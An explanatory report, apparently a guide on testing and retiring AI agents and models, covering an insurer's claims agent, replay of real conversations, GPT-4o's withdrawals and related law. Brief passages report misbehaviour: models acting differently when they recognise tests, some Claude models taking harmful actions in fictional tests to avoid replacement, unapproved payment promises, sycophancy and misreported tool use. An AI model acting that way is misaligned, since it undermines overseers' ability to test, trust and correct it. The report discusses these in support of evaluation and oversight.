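*Managed Agents tutorial* (Nowicki, 2026) describes a small test of an agent that sends customers' support tickets to one of four teams. A product manager wants more tickets about the company's API to reach the platform team, so she adds a rule that any ticket mentioning API usage, rate limits, quotas or request volume must go there. But the company bills by usage, so customers also mention usage when they ask about their bills.

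The test has 20 tickets, five for each team. The first prompt sends 19 to the right team, and the revised prompt sends 17. Billing's score falls from 4 out of 5 to 2, while the other three teams' scores stay at 5. Nowicki calls this a regression and returns to the first prompt, which again gets four of the five billing tickets right.

Five billing tickets are too few to establish a regression statistically. McNemar's test compares two versions on the same cases and uses only the cases whose result changed. If the two versions were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to get worse as to get better. If only two tickets changed and both got worse, the exact probability of a result at least this one-sided is

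p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5

So a difference this large would not be surprising even if the prompts were equally good. Significance at the usual 5% level requires at least six cases to change, all in the same direction, so a test with five billing tickets can never reach it.

Still, the product manager was right to return to the first prompt. Under the new rule, the agent is supposed to ignore the rest of the ticket, so anyone who reads the rule can predict that some billing questions will go to the wrong team. Going back also had almost no downside. The p-value means only that the test results alone don't prove the problem.

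The test also could not show any improvement from the revised prompt, because the first prompt already sent all five platform tickets to the right team. The test should have included the misdirected tickets that the product manager presumably had in mind when she wrote the rule.

### How many cases the insurer needs

The insurer wants to know whether the new version makes fewer unapproved promises than the old one. It draws its cases from real conversations about money, in their usual proportions, because deliberately difficult cases would give a rate that doesn't apply to ordinary customers. Suppose the old version makes unapproved promises of money in 10% of these cases, and the insurer wants to detect a fall to 4%. The insurer expects 7% of cases to improve and 1% to get worse.

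The number of cases depends on the share that changes in either direction, d = 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08, and on the net improvement, g = 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06:

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² ÷ g² ≈ 172

The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five. If the insurer's expectations were exactly right, the 172 cases would come out roughly as follows:

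| | New version waits for approval | New version promises without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version makes no promise** | 153 | 2 |
| **Old version promises without approval** | 12 | 5 |

Twelve cases improved and two got worse, which gives p = 0.013 on the exact test. The compatibility score is 153 ÷ 155, or about 99%. The insurer should still read the two cases that got worse, since they may have a common cause.

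The insurer needs about 172 cases if it tests both versions on the same ones, but about 283 for each version if it uses different ones. This pairing saves fewer cases when the two versions' results differ more often. If 10% improved and 4% got worse, the net improvement would still be 6 points, but the test would need about 303 cases. The formula is an approximation, and 172 cases give slightly less than 80% power with the exact test, so rounding up to 200 would be sensible.

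Running one case 172 times shows only how the agent behaves in that one situation, so it can't replace running 172 different cases. The insurer can repeat each case to reduce random variation but should count each case once.

People can probably do the grading. Reading both versions' conversations for 172 cases, at five minutes per conversation, would take about 29 hours. That is a modest amount of time compared with the weeks of unauthorized promises that a bad version could make.

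A successful comparison doesn't show that the new version is good enough. A 4% violation rate would mean unapproved promises in 16 out of 400 claims. Even if the new version made none in 172 cases, its true rate could be as high as about 1.7%, or about seven in 400 claims, because an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing all 172 cases. The insurer would need 598 cases without a violation to bring the upper limit down to 0.5%.

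The cases where nothing should change need a separate sample. If the new version broke 2% of them, the insurer would need 149 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 20 cases, the chance would be about one in three.

### Replaying the open claims

Real claims are messier than even a large set of written cases, so the insurer can copy its 400 open claims, remove the agent's last message from each copy, and have the new version write a replacement. It should connect the copies to a simulated payment service so that no money moves. The 30 claims with unpaid promises are especially useful because they test whether the agent confirms the promises the insurer has decided to keep without making new ones.

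OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the same method on a much larger scale. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations. For one test of coding agents, it used 120,000 of its employees' past sessions with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave. Letting the new model use real tools could have been dangerous, so another model simulated them. When that model had access to the original files and earlier tool results, the simulated sessions were almost impossible to distinguish from real ones.

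Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared predictions from simulated deployment with what happened after release. For types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons. Tests using difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused failures before, were right in 7 of 13. But across all 20 types of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, the simulations' predictions weren't clearly better than assuming nothing would change.

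Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error on the habit of using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns but found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, so the insurer should make its imitation payment service return the same delays and error messages as the real one.

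Replay also looks like ordinary work to the model, which matters because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified traditional tests as tests almost every time, but did so for only about 5% of both real and replayed conversations. Some models may also resist replacement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took harmful actions in fictional tests to avoid being replaced.

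OpenAI simulated only one reply per conversation, because simulating more didn't noticeably improve its estimates. The insurer should probably simulate several turns for some claims, since its agent may correctly ask for approval and then promise the money when the customer complains. Its 400 claims are also far fewer than OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations. If none of the 400 contained a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

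### From 40 claims to all of them

The insurer can next give the new version a small share of real work. Suppose it randomly assigns 40 new claims to the new version between days 10 and 13, and staff read every message before it goes out. If the agent tried to make unapproved promises in 4% of claims, the insurer would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one attempt. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be only 33%, so a trial of this size can reveal a common problem but can't rule out a rare one.

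After four days, most customers will still be waiting for a surveyor, so the trial also can't show how the new version handles a final settlement. Replaying claims that are already five weeks old is the only way to test this before day 14. The insurer could extend the trial to six weeks, but the provider would retire the old model soon afterwards.

After the switch, the insurer should measure real claims the same way it measured the tests. Williams and colleagues require this step in their method because it shows whether the predictions were right. If the insurer changed its definition of a violation on day 14, it couldn't tell whether the agent or the definition caused a new result.

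*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes two levels of alarm for AI agents at financial firms. After a moderate change, a person reviews the agent while it keeps working. After a large change, or a moderate one that persists, the agent is taken out of service until it passes its tests again. They tested the proposal only in a simulation with 17 invented agents, so it is unclear how well their thresholds would work in practice. Having two levels is still useful because the insurer can investigate a possible problem without stopping every claim.

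Suppose staff read 100 claims each week, and the insurer expects the agent to attempt an unapproved promise in 2% of them. Five or more attempts would occur by chance in about one week in 20, so five is a reasonable threshold for a review. Eight or more would occur in about one week in 1,000, so at that point the insurer should have people take over conversations about money. If the true rate rose to 6%, the insurer would start a review in 72% of weeks.

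Narayanan and Nagaraj also require a new baseline whenever the underlying model changes. The insurer needs one too, because its agent is supposed to behave differently after day 14. An alarm that compared the agent's behavior with the previous month's would go off because the agent had stopped making promises.

### When going back would restore the problem

Rollback means returning to an earlier version after a change goes wrong. In April 2025, within days of releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI withdrew it and returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version. This was a good remedy because the earlier version was acceptable and OpenAI could still run it. Rollback was also a good remedy for Nowicki's product manager, because her first prompt worked well and was still stored.

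The insurer is in a different position because it changed the norm to stop unapproved promises. If it restored the whole old version on day 16, the agent would be allowed to make them again. A rollback is a poor remedy whenever the old norm was unsafe, even if the new version has serious faults. The insurer should therefore be able to restore each part of the old version separately.

| Problem | What the insurer restores or corrects | What it keeps |
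|---|---|---|
| The replacement model loses details of claims | Returns to the old model, until day 60 | The revised prompt and the payment check |
| The revised prompt makes the agent refuse to discuss money | Corrects the wording | The ban on unapproved promises and the payment check |
| The agent still promises money without approval | Has people write messages about money | The payment check |

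The insurer tests this same combination, the old model with the revised prompt, for its open claims. If that test goes well, the insurer will have a fallback that doesn't bring back the old norm.

Returning to an earlier version usually changes only what happens next. Claims already open on the faulty version may stay on it, customers would still have the messages it sent, and its notes would still be in the shared memory. The insurer would have to find and correct these separately, which is easier if messages are labeled by version, as the notes are.

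The old model won't be available after day 60. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could offer a retired model again, but it hasn't promised to do so when a customer needs one. The insurer's fallback from that day has to be another model it has already tested with the revised norm, or people who can take over the claims.

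## Moving users who relied on the earlier behavior

A well-tested agent can still leave some users worse off, because they arranged their work or habits around what the old version did. Consider two invented customers of the insurer. A property manager who looks after 50 apartments books a plumber as soon as the agent promises a payment, but from day 14 she has to wait for a person to approve each payment. A retired man writes to the agent most evenings, partly about his damp ceiling and partly for companionship. When he opens another claim in the spring, the replacement model answers him more briskly.

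The property manager's work depends on the old behavior, and the retired man is attached to the agent's old manner. The same six measures help both, for different reasons.

| Measure | What it does for the property manager | What it does for the retired man |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Gives her time to change how she books repairs | Gives him time to get used to the idea |
| A reason | Tells her whether the change is likely to last | Tells him that he did nothing wrong |
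| A trial of the new version | Lets her test it on her usual requests | Lets him get to know it before the old one goes |
| Temporary access to the old version | Lets her finish the jobs in progress | Makes the ending less abrupt |
| Export | Preserves her records and instructions | Preserves conversations he wants to keep |
| Settings | Restore the format and detail she needs | Restore some of the warmth |

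Settings can restore earlier behavior only where the revised norm still allows it. The insurer can offer the retired man a setting for a warmer tone, but it can't offer the property manager one that allows unapproved promises again.

### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, once suddenly and once after an announcement, so the two approaches can be compared. GPT-4o had been the default since May 2024. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Each account lost the old models when it received GPT-5. If a user reopened an old chat, ChatGPT switched it to the nearest new equivalent, so a conversation begun with GPT-4o continued with GPT-5.

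Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the next day that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By August 12, all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later withdrawal. Built In's *How OpenAI Alienated Its Best Users With ChatGPT-5* reports that he also admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their workflows had been a mistake.

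OpenAI (2026) announced the second withdrawal of GPT-4o on January 29 and carried it out on February 13. It explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming and others had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
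|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Main reason | To spare users the choice between models | Better replacements and little remaining use |
| Time to compare old and new | None | About six months |
| Settings for the replacement | Few that addressed the complaints | Styles such as "Friendly", and controls for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Access afterwards | Restored to paying users within days | Longer for some business uses |

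The second withdrawal was much better, mainly because subscribers had been able to use both models side by side since August. But OpenAI didn't announce when that period would end until 15 days beforehand, so nobody could plan around it. Fifteen days is also short notice compared with the 60 that Anthropic promises developers.

The 0.1% figure means that most users had moved on, but it's hard to convert into a number of people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o after August, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the percentage includes everyone else. If it does, the share among paying users was higher. Someone who used GPT-4o once a week would also be missing from most days' counts. Willison put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000. The daily audience is smaller, but hundreds of thousands of people may still have been using GPT-4o.

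Organizations got somewhat more time. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a switch that lets a workspace administrator turn on older models for a limited period so staff can finish projects. OpenAI lists GPT-4o among those models but states on the same page that GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) mentions longer retention for some Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions.

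A determined user could have kept using GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. But OpenAI removed `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, on February 17, four days after the retirement. The newest remaining fixed snapshot was from November 2024, so it lacked later changes that some users had come to like.

### What the protesters wrote

Users protested against both withdrawals on social media, mostly under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) and *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analyze the protesters' posts, as does Wu.

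| Study | Posts | Who coded them | Posts expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English on X, August 6–14, 2025 | Two researchers | 27% |
| Naito | 74 in Japanese and 76 in English, mostly on X, August 8–9, 2025 | The author and an AI model | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English ones |
| Wu | 61,846 in 38 languages on X, August 2025 to March 2026 | GPT-4o mini | 37% of posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o |

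The percentages in the last column measure different things. Lai counted any post that described GPT-4o as a companion or mourned it, and a post could have several codes or none. Naito put each post in one category and resolved doubtful cases in favor of the more emotional one, which would raise the share. Wu counted posts that cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, as a share of the 22,879 that gave any reason.

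Lai's counts are the most useful for separating reliance on GPT-4o for work from attachment to it. She found reliance for work in 192 posts (13%), including one from a user who called the model a partner in a creative business and its loss without notice a huge blow. She found attachment in 402 posts, including one from a user who had named the model and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Both appeared in 93 posts, nearly half of those about work. Wu found a similar overlap. Of the posts that valued GPT-4o for personal support and a shared history of working together, 63% also cited trust or a relationship. An operator therefore can't sort its users neatly into two groups and write to each separately.

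Lai also examined whether people who felt they had lost a choice protested differently. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made demands about rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with about 15% of the rest. Grief was no more common in those posts. But only 31 posts used such words, and people who think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced". Lai calls the loss of choice a key catalyst in her abstract but treats the result as an association in her analysis.

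Wu found a specific demand in 27,560 of the protesters' posts. Of these, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for continued access to the old model, 20% for more control over model choice, and 12% for fairer transitions, with reasonable notice and adequate replacements. Only 1% asked for compensation. An operator can meet several of these demands even when it can't keep the old version.

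Wu's figures are provisional because the coding hasn't been fully checked. So far one person has recoded the reasons users gave in 200 posts, and agreement with a panel of five AI models was moderate to good. The coding of demands and general themes hasn't had the same check.

### What a sample of protesters can't show

Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. People who liked GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had no reason to use the hashtag, so the posts don't show that 27% of ChatGPT's users were attached to GPT-4o, or that most Japanese users were. The samples could also miss people who were deeply attached but too embarrassed to say so in public.

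The posts also don't show how long the distress lasted. Only 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted whether any replacement was adequate, but users who found one may have stopped posting. Lai adds that people write for an audience and may exaggerate.

To find out how many users a change has hurt, an operator needs to survey a random sample of all its users, which outside researchers can't do. It could question the same people before the change and a month later. Complaints are still useful, since a single detailed one may reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

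### What had changed in the model

Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on topics like grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and romantic attachment to an AI. They ran each conversation five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

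| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. On average, GPT-5-mini recognized crises better than GPT-4o but gave more advice that the judge thought should be left to professionals. The differences were larger in some conversations. When a scripted minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for detecting the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o on the safety of its advice.

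Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in safety for a loss of empathy. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they didn't ask any users. All three models also scored close to the top of the scale for empathy, so the judge's scores may not capture a difference that people would notice. The users who protested had months of history with the model, and some missed its humor or its help with fiction, which a ten-turn script about distress doesn't measure.

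The models in the experiment also differ from the ones the protesters were comparing. Paying subscribers moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, whereas the experiment used GPT-5-mini through the API with a short system prompt. The experiment is still good evidence that a newer model can feel colder to some users without being less empathetic by a clinical standard. The insurer could make a similar check by asking the retired man what he misses. If he misses being called by his first name, a setting can fix that.

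### Anthropic's advice to users, and an exception for one model

People mourned AI models before GPT-4o disappeared. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco on August 2, 2025, for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic was retiring.

Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends that users who relied on an older model try newer ones as soon as Anthropic announces its retirement, and compare them with the old one on the prompts and conversations that matter most. Users can turn on memory and let Claude search past chats so that a new model can pick up their preferences. They can also keep instructions and background documents in a Project, a workspace whose contents Claude reads in every conversation there.

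The most practical suggestion is that users who can't describe what they liked ask Claude to read some of their favorite conversations and write instructions for itself based on them. This would help with work as well as tone, since a writer could recover the format and level of criticism they had been getting. But these instructions, like the agent's notes, may repeat a norm that has since been replaced.

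Anthropic admits that these methods "can only go so far" in reproducing a particular model. It also advises users to remember, when relating to a model, that most of the company's models have been deprecated about a year after release. This advice is honest, and probably more useful at the start of a relationship with a model than at the end.

Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but all paying users can still choose it on claude.ai and developers can request it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers valued its character. It also acted out of uncertainty about whether models have interests of their own. Anthropic interviewed Opus 3 before retiring it, and now publishes the model's essays because Opus 3 had expressed an interest in sharing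 its reflections.

Anthropic makes no such commitment for other models, since the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. An operator that wanted to follow this example would therefore have to choose which versions to keep available. The users who complain most aren't necessarily those who would lose most, so the operator should also consider how many people still use each version and whether the replacement meets their needs.

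### Whether to keep a model that may harm its users

One reason to keep GPT-4o longer is that losing it suddenly could harm some users. Willison reports that Casey Fiesler, a professor who discussed the August withdrawal on TikTok, thought ChatGPT should be more careful with personal advice, but that someone already relying on it could suffer if it disappeared without warning. Some of the posts Lai collected came from people who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety or depression. Nobody can verify these accounts from a post, but an operator that removes the model overnight risks harming such people. Adults can also reasonably object when a company decides for them which tool suits their work.

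There is also a serious case against the earlier behavior. OpenAI acknowledged in summer 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI and Character.AI, which offers AI characters to talk to, face lawsuits over emotional dependency, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. The studies of posts can neither confirm nor refute the allegations in these lawsuits, but Keeman and Keeman's scenario with a self-harming minor points to the same weakness.

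Optional access may also concentrate the risk. If only the most attached users stay with the old model, dependency will be more common among its users, and a low share of total use would be a poor measure of the danger to them. Naito warns that attachment makes later safety changes harder, because users experience them as the loss of a companion.

OpenAI didn't rely on this argument in its January 2026 announcement, which mentions better replacements and low use but not safety. The company also left GPT-4o available to developers, whose own customers could include vulnerable people. These decisions would be hard to explain if OpenAI thought the model was too dangerous to keep in ChatGPT for six more months.

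OpenAI had already tried a compromise. From September 2025, Wu reports, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This limits the risk where the old model is weakest and leaves it available for uses such as writing a short story. But it takes the model away when an attached user most wants it. In about a fifth of the posts with demands, users objected to interventions in the model's behavior, such as this switching.

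On this evidence, the six months of overlap were reasonable for people who used GPT-4o for work. For people who relied on it emotionally, it would have been safer to announce in August when access would end, keep it available to adults until then, and tell them in advance which conversations another model would handle. A known end date gives people time to find other support, while open-ended access lets them become more dependent. If an operator had strong evidence that a model was causing deaths, it should withdraw the model at once and focus on helping the people who had relied on it.

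### What EU law requires when a digital service changes

Consumers in the European Union have some legal protection when a company changes a service they use. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive (Directive 2019/770) covers digital content and services that a trader supplies over a period of time. A trader may always make changes that keep the service working as the contract requires. To go further than that, it has to meet these conditions:

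1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The consumer pays nothing extra.
3. The trader explains the change clearly and comprehensibly.
4. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the trader also gives notice reasonably in advance. The notice must be in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. It must describe the change, say when it will happen, and explain the right to terminate or to keep the unmodified version.

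If a change affects a consumer in more than a minor way, the consumer can terminate the contract free of charge within 30 days. The 30 days start when the consumer receives the information or when the trader makes the change, whichever is later. A consumer who paid in advance gets a refund for the remaining period. Consumers who terminate can also ask for content they created with the service, with some exceptions.

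The right to terminate doesn't apply if the trader lets the consumer keep the service without the change, at no extra cost, and that version still conforms to the contract. This gives companies a reason to keep the old version available alongside the new one for a time. But Article 19 doesn't oblige them to, and it requires notice "reasonably in advance" without setting a minimum number of days.

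Suppose a ChatGPT subscriber in Spain received OpenAI's notice on January 29 and lost GPT-4o on February 13. If the loss counted as more than minor, the subscriber would have had until March 15 to terminate the contract. The directive requires an objective assessment, based on the purpose of the service and the features normal for services of its type, so grief alone would probably not be enough. Whether the loss counted is debatable. The subscriber could point out that OpenAI had offered GPT-4o by name to paying users. OpenAI could reply that the subscription is for an assistant whose models change regularly, and that the replacement can do everything the old one did.

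Article 19 also helps the two kinds of user unequally. It protects consumers, so someone who subscribes for business purposes generally can't rely on it, even if their income depends on the old behavior. An attached user is more likely to qualify, but may have little use for a right to leave. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining to get something changed). Users who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers couldn't take it to a competitor, so they protested instead.

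### China's rules for human-like services

China has rules specifically for AI services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Five government bodies published them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The rules treat change and termination differently (provisions translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

When a provider ends a service, Article 20 requires it to tell users in advance, but sets no minimum notice period. If advance notice is impossible, the provider must promptly publish an announcement. When new technology significantly changes a service, Article 22 requires a safety assessment and a report to the provincial internet authority. The rules don't require the provider to warn users that their companion is about to behave differently, so a provider that replaced a companion's model might have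 to inform only the government.

Two other articles affect a transition. Article 10 makes providers set safety requirements for every stage of a service, including upgrades and termination. Article 16 makes them let users copy and delete their chat histories. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists fines of up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, or up to 200,000 for those that endanger someone's life or health and cause harm. The higher maximum is about $30,000, a small sum for a large platform, but the authorities can also order the platform to stop providing the service.

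Several companies closed their custom agents before the rules took effect. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), ByteDance told Doubao users on July 3 that the feature would close on July 15, 12 days later. Alibaba told Qwen users on July 4 that human-like and user-created agents would stop working on July 10, six days later, and that users would lose their agents' settings and earlier conversations. The companies had known the text of the rules for almost three months, so they could probably have given more notice.

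Doubao handled the data better. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that users could view and export their agents' information and conversations until October 15, when Doubao would permanently delete them. But Doubao explained the closure only as a product adjustment. Someone who had talked to the same character for a year might reasonably want to know that a new law was involved, since that would help them judge whether another app was likely to close its agents too.

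### The insurer's notice

Neither set of rules is likely to bind the insurer. The EU directive excludes financial services, including insurance. The Chinese rules exclude customer service unless it involves continuing emotional interaction, so an agent might lose that exemption if it encouraged the retired man's evening conversations. The insurer may have duties under insurance law. It also has a practical reason to write to its customers, because someone who doesn't know about the approval rule may order a carpet too early.

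The notice should go out on day 7 to customers whose claims will move to the revised norm, and the first message on any claim opened after that should include the same information. Customers whose claims will finish under the old norm don't need the notice, since nothing will change for them until they open another claim. A person should also contact each of the 30 customers with unpaid promises.

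The insurer can lower the agent's limit for that week in case customers rush to collect promises. The insurer should still announce the change before day 14, because the property manager needs time to warn her plumbers.

> **From [date], a person will approve payments on your claim**
>
> You have an open claim with us, number [number]. Until now, our automated assistant could promise you small payments by itself. From [date], a member of our staff will approve every payment before the assistant tells you the amount. We are making this change because nobody was checking those promises before you received them.
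>
> You will have a decision within one working day of asking. Please wait for it before you order work or goods that you expect us to pay for. If you need urgent help to prevent further damage, such as a plumber for a leak, call [number] at any time and a person will decide during the call.
>
> If the assistant has already promised you a payment, this letter does not withdraw the promise. A member of our staff will contact you about it by [date].
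>
> We have kept your documents and contact preferences, so you don't need to send us anything again. You can download your conversations at [address], ask for shorter or more detailed updates, or speak to a person at any stage.
>
> If this change causes you a problem or costs you money, tell us at [address]. If you disagree with our answer, you can complain to [independent body].

The notice gives the real reason, even though that reason makes the insurer look a little careless. A phrase such as "to improve our service" would leave customers guessing, and some would assume that the insurer wanted to pay less. The notice doesn't mention the replacement model because these claims will stay on the old one. The insurer should separately tell new customers and people who open another claim that the assistant may sound different and that they can adjust its tone.

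The insurer has to be able to keep the promises in its letter. If one in ten of its 400 customers asks for money on the same day, staff will have 40 requests to check, which will take ten hours at 15 minutes each. The insurer therefore needs at least two people on the task and someone on call for emergencies. If it can't provide them, it should promise two working days instead.

Customers will also ask the agent what the letter means, so the agent needs the text before they receive it. The testers can add questions about the letter to their cases, such as "Does this mean you're not paying me?", asked once by a customer who was given a promise and once by a customer who wasn't.

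The insurer could offer a trial to people who work with the agent regularly. The property manager could send a few of her usual requests to a test version in the week before the switch. She would probably find that a day's delay is manageable for a damp wall but not for a burst pipe, and would then know to use the emergency number.

The insurer can't offer her temporary access to the old behavior after day 14 if her claims have moved, but it can still offer the quick, dependable answer she used it to get. If many customers have the same need, the insurer could authorize a person to approve emergency repairs up to a fixed amount for a whole building before anything breaks.

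A month after the switch, the insurer should call a random sample of customers, including those who haven't complained. Suppose it reaches 100 and ten say that they lost money or had to delay a repair because of the change. The true share of customers affected could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. Even 5% would mean that about 20 in every 400 customers had a problem, and only three of those 20 might have complained. That rate would justify faster approvals or a clearer letter.
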